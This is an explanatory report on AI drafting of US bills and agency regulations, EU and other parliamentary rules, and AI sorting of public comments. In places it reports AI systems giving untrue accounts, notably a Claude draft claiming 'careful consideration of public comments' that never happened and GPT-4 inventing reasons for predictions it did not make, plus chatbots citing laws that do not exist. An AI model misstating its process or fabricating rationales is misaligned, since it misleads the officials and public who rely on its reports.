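An AI draft can also be wrong in ways a lawyer can't catch by looking something up. Wade Ballou, who led the House Office of the Legislative Counsel from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI will miss the nuances of whether to provide money as a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. Suppose a staffer asks for a bill that "gives families $1,000 for childcare". A $1,000 deduction saves $370 for a family taxed at 37%, but only $120 for a family taxed at 12%. A $1,000 credit saves both families $1,000, as long as they owe that much tax. A grant can also reach families who owe no tax. All three fit the staffer's request, but if the chatbot chooses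 the deduction, richer families will get more even though the staffer didn't ask for that.

The best explanation for an AI-drafted bill would list the questions the request left open and the draft's answer to each. For a childcare bill, these would include the form of the payment, who counts as a family, whether residents of the District of Columbia qualify and when payments begin. The lawyer can't settle these questions but can send them back to the member.

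Expert drafters used to ask about the policy behind a bill before writing it. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the methods of Ward Hussey, the principal tax drafter in the House for much of the postwar period. Members might first discuss a proposal as a concept. Hussey then questioned their staff about the policy choices, the consequences and other ways to reach the same goal. He and a colleague, John Buckley, wrote the law only after those discussions. In the mid-1990s the House's tax committee began to require legislative text before it formally considered a proposal, so drafting could start before anyone had settled the policy. With a chatbot, a staffer can have a complete bill before anyone has asked about the policy choices or their consequences.

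According to Politico's sources, staff who use AI to draft bills don't have to learn the issue as deeply. They are then less likely to notice an error before the draft reaches a lawyer. Burke told the subcommittee that the office teaches staff to understand and explain legislation mainly by drafting it with them, and that its workload already left too little time for this.

TaxProf Blog suggests that AI could restore part of the older method if staff used it while working back and forth with experts, rather than as the only step between an idea and a bill. For instance, a chatbot could ask whether the member wants a credit or a deduction and show what each would pay to three typical families. Wrong citations should become rarer as drafting tools gain access to up-to-date law, but that access won't reveal which families the member wants to help.

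### What AI offers a small office

Burgat, an expert quoted by NOTUS, argues that Congress often lacks the capacity to process the information it is responsible for, and that AI can do much of the time-consuming work of summarising it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), aides reported using chatbots to write amendments to spending bills, suggest hearing witnesses and prepare questions for them, but acknowledged that the tools occasionally invent bills that don't exist.

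Without AI, a member's office that can't draft a bill may depend on text from an outside group with an interest in the result. An AI draft at least starts from the member's own request, although its errors may be harder to predict than the group's bias.

The Congressional Research Service, which summarises bills for members of Congress, also has a backlog of thousands of bills, according to Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library of Congress, which houses the service, asked for $5.4 million to build an AI platform. But Wilson recounts that the acting librarian, Robert Newlen, told Congress that the service could not risk a single invented fact or bad citation.

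Wilson thinks no AI system can meet that standard, and warns that an expensive platform would sit unused. Both positions are too general. A wrong citation in a bill summary does little harm if each sentence links to the clause it describes, since readers can check it quickly, and many bills now have no summary at all. The same mistake in the text of a bill can become law. Congress could therefore accept a higher error rate in work that readers can most easily check.

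Some legislators use AI to test text as well as to write it. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, built a "Byrd Bot" to help draft a budget proposal. The tool generates provisions that comply with the Byrd Rule, under which every provision must affect the budget if the Senate is to pass the bill by a simple majority. News From The States reports that Odenbach, a South Dakota legislator, asked the chatbot Grok for first drafts of bills. When a colleague asked whether one of Odenbach's tax bills would work within the state's existing system, Odenbach replied that it "probably should have" gone through an AI "constitutional stress test".

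A tool that only raises objections seems safer than one that drafts, because a lawyer can discard a bad objection without changing the bill, but doing so can take a lot of time. At the European Parliament, an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and the institution's lawyers needed two days to prove the advice wrong.

### Rules in other parliaments

Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, recounts a case that the European Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described at an event in November 2026. Parliament officials are worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace debate with colleagues, and that people should know when AI has been used.

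The European Parliament's administration is preparing guidelines based on being open about using AI, keeping sensitive files out of public tools, and checking all work before it goes out. Staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but MEPs don't have to disclose using AI to help with an amendment, a question or a speech. Binding rules for MEPs, who have the most power over the final text, may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure.

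The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the international organisation of national parliaments, reports in *Implementing AI in parliaments* that 88% of parliaments now use AI, based on preliminary data for 2026. That figure covers all uses, not only drafting. The organisation also found that members and staff often use AI without declaring it, turning to tools their parliament hasn't approved. Officials from 23 parliaments see this "shadow AI" as a sign that the approved tools don't meet people's needs, according to Rey's *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (2026). Wilson adds that approval of a new tool in the US House can take more than a year, and that staff are often unsure what they may use.

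Undisclosed use is hard to measure. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) applied an interpretable text classifier to statements from the British and Swedish parliaments. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported in September that researchers had found AI-written text in up to 15% of speeches in those two countries, and that none of the speakers had disclosed it. Classifiers can mistake formulaic human prose, which is common in parliamentary speeches, for a chatbot's. The 15% figure also covers only speeches, so it doesn't measure how many bills AI has helped to write.

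Chile's Chamber of Deputies has a stricter rule. According to Rey, every institutional document there must carry a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement, and nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source, even if its content is sound. This gives staff a reason to read what they send out, but also to change a few words and choose a different colour. The label would not show how carefully they had read the rest.

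Mark Egge, who spoke at a conference of American state legislatures, would match the amount of human review to the stakes of the decision. That would save effort on routine documents, but the stakes of a bill are not always apparent from its text. For example, a one-line definition of "state" can decide whether residents of the District of Columbia are eligible for a programme.

Rey works with the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit where Wilson is also a director. The foundation favours permanently reserving some functions for people, such as voting, signing and authenticating the official record. It also favours giving AI tools access to the parliament's own records. Mauritius has built a similar tool and had rules in place before introducing it. A chatbot that could read the current Rural Clinics Act would probably have cited the right paragraph.

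### How a law differs from a loan or a dose

A legislature can count how often its staff catch wrong citations in AI drafts, and test them by planting some, but it has no comparable way to count how often they were right to reject an AI's choice of policy. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and a doctor can see within an hour whether a patient's blood pressure has risen. But if Congress raises the limit on grants for clinic staff and fewer rural clinics close over the next five years, the reason may be the grants or an improved economy. Members may also disagree about whether keeping those clinics open was worth the money.

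Researchers know more about judges who receive AI advice, though their findings may not apply to legislatures. American judges often see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the effects of these scores and conclude that they have been modest at most. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendations about 70% of the time, but their rates of both kinds of error were no different from those of judges without the scores. Other studies also found frequent overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that some of the 62 judges they studied did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, while the less successful ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state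 addresses, which do little to predict misconduct. In a study of sentencing, judges who departed from the advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on the scores too much, and in one study the scores' influence declined over time.

Unlike a judge, who decides alone, no single member of Congress can accept or reject a bill for everyone. Committees, both chambers and usually the president all have a chance to stop a bad provision, but each can assume that someone else has read it, which is more tempting when there is a lot of text. Burke described how the annual defence bill for 2025 left its committee with 1,008 pages and grew to 1,484 after members filed more than 1,387 amendments and the House agreed to 338. Two parties may also have settled on an awkward phrase because neither would accept a clearer one, and an AI that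 tidies the phrase could unintentionally undo their agreement.

Lawmakers also owe the public a different kind of reason. A lender that refuses an applicant has to report accurately what lowered the score in its model. Voters are entitled to know why their representative thinks clinics should get more money for staff, and an accurate account of why a chatbot wrote "$80,000" is of little use to them. A member who never made that choice has no reason to give. A chatbot can supply a persuasive one afterwards. In experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote reasons for predictions it had not made. Debate offers some protection, because opponents can ask questions that the prepared text doesn't answer.

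#### Knowledge and judgment

Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that AI can greatly strengthen the epistemic functions of legislatures, but that legislative judgment should remain with institutions that have democratic authority (Legal Theory Blog, *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance*, 2026). The epistemic functions are acquiring, organising, analysing, comparing and communicating knowledge. Legislatures exercise judgment when they decide the future direction of the law, balance competing public interests, justify their choices publicly and take responsibility for them.

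For the clinics bill, AI could find every statute that mentions the grants, estimate how many clinics lack a nurse and summarise what other countries have tried. Members would decide whether to spend the money on clinics or on something else.

Zamboni supports the distinction by arguing that legislation creates the future, while AI depends on knowledge of the past. This argument is weaker than the one about authority. Human drafters also learn from old statutes and copy their wording, and a chatbot can draft a rule that no country has tried if someone asks for one. The argument about authority would hold even if an AI could predict the effects of laws perfectly, because voters can remove a legislator whose priorities they reject but can't remove a chatbot.

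Chiocchetti thinks drafting and reviewing laws must remain the job of MEPs, but that AI can help staff sort through thousands of amendments. This boundary is harder to find in practice than in theory, because sorting can affect what members debate even when it looks like organising knowledge. If the AI groups forty amendments as "minor changes to definitions", members may never discuss the one that excludes tribal nations. Whether a chatbot drafts a tax break as a credit or a deduction also looks like a technical matter, but it affects which families gain.

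A legislature could deal with such cases by requiring staff to list the open questions in a draft and name the person who answered each one. For the childcare bill, the list might record that a member chose a credit because low-income families would get more from it than from a deduction. Colleagues could then challenge that reason, and the member could explain it to voters.

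## AI-drafted regulations in United States agencies

Congress delegates the details of many laws to agencies such as the Department of Transportation, whose regulations, or rules, are legally binding. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must generally publish a proposed rule and invite public comments. It must then respond to the significant comments and justify the final rule, whereas a member of Congress can vote for a bill without explaining why. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) says that final rules are often hundreds of pages long.

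In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) explains these duties as a response to agencies' reliance on experts. Agencies need experts to regulate complex technology, but courts, Congress and the public find experts' decisions hard to oversee. Records and written reasons make oversight possible, though Caputo adds that the accumulated procedures have made government less effective.

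A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence. The court considers the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers can't save a rule by offering a better argument later. Agencies must also give reasons for repealing a rule. In the State Farm case of 1983, the Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department's road safety agency, which had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts without considering whether to require airbags alone.

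### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter entered keywords on a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. An employee noticed that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part people would have to obey.

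The presenter expected staff to catch Gemini's errors. Agencies give their reasons in the preambles of these documents, but the presenter called most of what goes into the preambles "word salad", according to one employee.

At a January meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a goal of taking a rule from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He said getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he also said the department didn't need perfect or even very good rules. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone."

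Some employees were alarmed. The department's rules help prevent plane crashes and gas pipeline explosions, and writing them requires knowing the subject and existing statutes, regulations and court decisions. One employee thought staff would be left proofreading AI drafts. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, so it would have fewer people to find mistakes like those chatbots already make in bills.

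ProPublica also reported that the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January. It is unclear whether the department has published that rule or any other that Gemini drafted. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a May memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) wrote that nobody yet knew whether such a rule would survive in court.

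The lawsuits reported so far seek information about agencies' use of AI, and none challenges an AI-drafted rule. The legal group Democracy Forward sued for records in June 2025, according to Government Executive (2025). Student Defense (2026) sued the Education Department after the department failed to answer requests about its use of AI in rulemaking. According to Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*, the Department of Veterans Affairs implied in a final rule that it had used AI but declined to say how.

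In an AI policy dated 26 August, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. The policy doesn't say what the employee must check or how long the review should take. It also provides for prompts and outputs to be automatically destroyed after seven days, although staff must first move any official records to a proper archive. If staff don't treat a prompt as a record, it could disappear long before anyone challenges the resulting regulation.

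### Choosing rules to repeal

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for a time, proposed using a language model to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The tool would pick out regulations that no statute required, draft the repeal documents and analyse public comments.

In its slides, DOGE promised that policy and legal teams would "make all the decisions", according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, but it gave them very little time. It allowed 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds per comment, according to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. Lawyers would get 30 minutes for each proposed or final rule, according to Dooling's *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and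 Other Sleights of Hand*. For a rule with 100,000 comments, the time allowed for comments comes to about 17 minutes, enough for a person who needs two minutes per comment to read eight of them.

The test for choosing rules to repeal was also too narrow, because the lack of a statutory requirement is not enough reason to repeal a rule. In State Farm, the statute told the department to set safety standards but did not require airbags. DOGE's tool might correctly have marked the airbag rule as optional, but the department would still have needed good reasons to repeal it.

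In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, Goodwin and Salem describe the use of SweetREX, a repeal tool built mainly on Gemini. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations, and reportedly to write all of the repeals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool's recommendations. Goodwin and Salem do not report how many errors the tool made or how often staff disagreed with it.

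A low rate of disagreement would not show that the tool was accurate, because staff might accept recommendations they think are wrong to save time. Suppose a staff member reviews 100 recommendations and thinks 20 are wrong. If accepting one takes a minute and justifying a disagreement takes an hour, accepting all 100 takes under two hours, while rejecting the 20 and accepting the rest takes more than 21 hours. Requiring reasons for acceptances as well, as Sargeant and colleagues recommend for lenders, would remove much of this incentive.

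The expected wave of repeals had not appeared by February 2026, according to Ascher and Lewis, and DOGE had already disbanded. The idea has continued without DOGE, however, and the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents, according to Ascher (2026) in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*.

### An AI draft compared with the real rule

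Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, tested how well an AI could draft a final rule. Raso gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a proposed Transportation Department rule on refunding baggage fees when bags arrive late, along with the public comments. Of about 29 comments, 14 came from airlines and four from consumer groups. Raso compared Claude's draft with the final rule the department issued. Raso also had Claude write a second draft using only four of the comments, two from each side, that covered most of the issues.

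| | Department's proposal | Department's final rule | Claude with all comments | Claude with four comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due after a domestic delay of | 12 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| Refund due after an international delay of | 25 hours | 15 or 30 hours, depending on the flight's length | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Delay starts when the passenger | Can leave the plane | Can leave the plane | Reports the bag missing | Can leave the plane |

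When Claude was given all the comments, its changes to the proposal favoured the airlines. When it was given equal numbers of comments from each side, its draft was closer to the actual rule. Raso concludes that the number of people taking a position may have influenced Claude, although agencies are supposed to weigh the strength of the arguments. The draft's responses to comments were also too brief and left out some issues.

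Raso tested only one rule, and the two drafts could have differed partly by chance, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Leaving out comments also removes some arguments, which could also have changed the draft. A cleaner test would add ten copies of one airline's comment and see whether the deadline changed. Current models would probably write a fuller draft, but that wouldn't show whether they still count comments instead of weighing their arguments.

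In its draft, Claude wrote that the department had set the deadlines "after careful consideration of public comments." This was untrue because the draft was only a test and nobody at the department had considered any comments. It would also have been untrue if an official had signed the draft without reading the comments.

### Whether an AI's text can be the agency's reasons

Suppose a Transportation Department official wants to please the airlines and asks Gemini to write a rule giving them 18 hours to deliver delayed bags on domestic flights. Gemini's draft includes the argument that where there is only one flight a day, a bag that misses its plane can't arrive within 12 hours. Several airlines had made this argument in their comments, but the official had never thought about it.

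The real department considered infrequent flights and replied that airlines could hire couriers to meet the deadline. An official who looked into Gemini's argument might reach the same conclusion and restore the 12-hour deadline. What the official does before signing determines whether the argument can count as the agency's reason.

| What the official does | Is the argument the official's reason? | What the published rule shows |
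|---|---|---|
| Checks flight schedules and courier services, finds the argument sound, and would have chosen 12 hours otherwise | Yes, even though Gemini thought of it | The argument for 18 hours |
| Skims the draft and signs it | No | The same argument |
| Decides on 18 hours whatever the evidence, and tells Gemini to reject all criticism | No, it is a pretext | The same argument |

The difficulty for a court is that the published text could be identical in all three cases.

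Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think courts would usually accept an AI-drafted rule. The Act doesn't forbid agencies from using computers to gather evidence or even recommend policies. If evidence supports the published rule, and the agency answers the significant comments and explains the rule coherently, a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something else raises suspicion. If the agency ignores the courier option after commenters raised it, the court can strike the rule down whether a person or an AI wrote it.

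Jones and Ünel add that agencies already fell short of the Act's ideal. Agencies settle much of a rule before they take comments, and they often hire contractors to read the comments. An official who signs a 300-page document written by subordinates may not have thought through every argument in it either.

Ascher and Lewis argue that merely approving an AI's text would breach the agency's duties. The Act lets an agency adopt a rule only after considering the relevant material, and Congress expected the agency to do some actual reasoning. They warn that a court could find an unexamined justification "contrived", the word the Supreme Court used in 2019 about the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for planning to ask about citizenship in the census. The Secretary had said the question would help enforce voting rights law, but the evidence showed that this was not the real reason.

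They also argue that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it considers the output reliable, as it already must for a mathematical model. This requirement is strongest when the rule depends on the output itself, such as Gemini's estimate of how many bags arrive late. If the official only takes an argument from Gemini and confirms it with flight schedules, the schedules are the evidence, and Gemini's reliability matters much less.

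Dooling goes further, arguing that officials who must give the public reasons for their decisions may not outsource writing those reasons, even if they edit the result. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", because putting the argument on paper exposes a flaw in it. An official who edits a finished draft misses that test and may accept the draft's framing, particularly when busy. Dooling doesn't expect cabinet secretaries to write rules themselves, since a rule is the work of the whole agency, but treats an AI as outside the agency, like a lobbyist.

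In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida gives another reason to treat staff and AI differently. An employee told to rebut every critical comment may develop doubts while writing and can raise them with a manager, whereas an AI told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" may simply do so. Aida imagines a housing rule for which the AI-written replies to comments look more thorough than usual, although nobody at the agency has read even the best comments in full.

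Jones and Ünel are probably right about what courts will do, because judges are reluctant to investigate what officials were thinking. But a court can uphold a rule even if nobody held the reasons given for it. The experiment by Lane and colleagues also gives some support to Dooling's worry about editing, since written rationales made evaluators more compliant without improving their decisions. Still, a complete ban on AI drafting seems too strict, because the official who checks the schedules and couriers has reasoned about the rule, and it shouldn't matter where the argument came from.

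As a compromise, officials could write a page before seeing any AI draft, giving their main reasons, the strongest objection and what evidence would change their mind. The AI could then expand on it. This wouldn't guarantee good judgement, but it would leave a record of the official's own reasoning, which a court could compare with the final text.

Jones and Ünel suggest that the AI set out several possible standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and that the agency choose among them. This would make it harder for an agency to overlook alternatives, as the road safety agency did in State Farm.

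Explaining how Gemini reached its argument would not solve the problem. Jones and Ünel note that staff may be unable to confirm that an AI's justification reflects how it reached its output. In rulemaking, however, the published reasons must reflect the agency's thinking, not Gemini's. The model's hidden reasoning matters more if it affected which options the official saw. Goodwin and Salem warn that this reasoning could introduce stereotypes from the training data, which the agency would be forbidden to consider.

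#### When courts should look more closely

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggest that courts should scrutinize a rule more closely when Congress has left the agency many value judgements, when AI wrote the substance of the rule, or when the rule affects people's rights or safety. An aviation safety rule drafted by Gemini would deserve close review on at least two of these grounds. An AI-written summary that staff can check against the original documents would raise fewer concerns.

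Any such approach depends on courts knowing that the agency used AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher recommends using the comment process to ask agencies for their prompts, the AI's outputs and details of how staff checked them. In the baggage deadline example, the prompt would be the best evidence of a pretext, but under the department's policy it could be deleted within a week.

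### Sorting public comments

Agencies used computers to sort public comments long before anyone proposed using Gemini to write rules. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses generative AI to classify each commenter as supportive of, opposed to or neutral about a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments by topic and sentiment.

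Neither report gives accuracy figures for these tools. Raso found that Claude's summaries generally captured the major points and thought they could save staff significant time, but did not measure their error rate.

Ascher's *First Principles* essay proposes that agencies should not use AI for tasks where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but cannot easily check an AI's claim that it fits every relevant decision. Ascher is unsure whether this principle would rule out using AI to summarize public comments.

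How many comments staff should read themselves depends on what the agency needs to know. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and an AI labels each one as for or against the rule. Reading them all at two minutes each would take staff about 667 hours, while reading a random sample of 400 would take about 13. If the AI mislabelled 20 of the 400, its overall error rate is probably between 3% and 7%, which may be good enough for a rough count.

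Agencies must respond to significant comments, and they don't decide rules by counting supporters. The most important objection may come from only a few people. If ten of the 20,000 comments point out the same engineering flaw, there is about an 82% chance that the random sample of 400 includes none of them. The AI could miss all ten and still look 95% accurate. The list of serious objections is therefore more useful than the number of supporters, but much harder to check.

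Ascher suggests two better tests. An agency could have the AI summarise comments from past rulemakings and compare the results with its own earlier analysis. For a new rule, staff could select comments they consider significant and check whether the AI's summary includes them. They could look for these in submissions from engineers, state governments and people who would have to comply, although important comments can also come from people unknown to the agency.

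An agency could lose an entire rule if an AI summarizes public comments inaccurately. Ascher and Lewis cite a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. Officials could also skew a summary on purpose. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer quoted by Government Executive, fears that they could tell an AI to ignore any comment mentioning race or gender. A published log linking every comment to its category and the agency's response would let commenters check how the agency treated theirs.

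AI also makes it easy to produce comments in bulk. Skerry describes how Southern California's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the plan. This doesn't prove that the comments changed the outcome. But if agencies use models that are influenced by the number of comments, as Claude seemed to be in Raso's test, a campaign could influence a draft by repeating one argument thousands of times. Grouping identical arguments before the AI processes them would reduce the effect of repetition, and staff could check each group against a few of the original comments.
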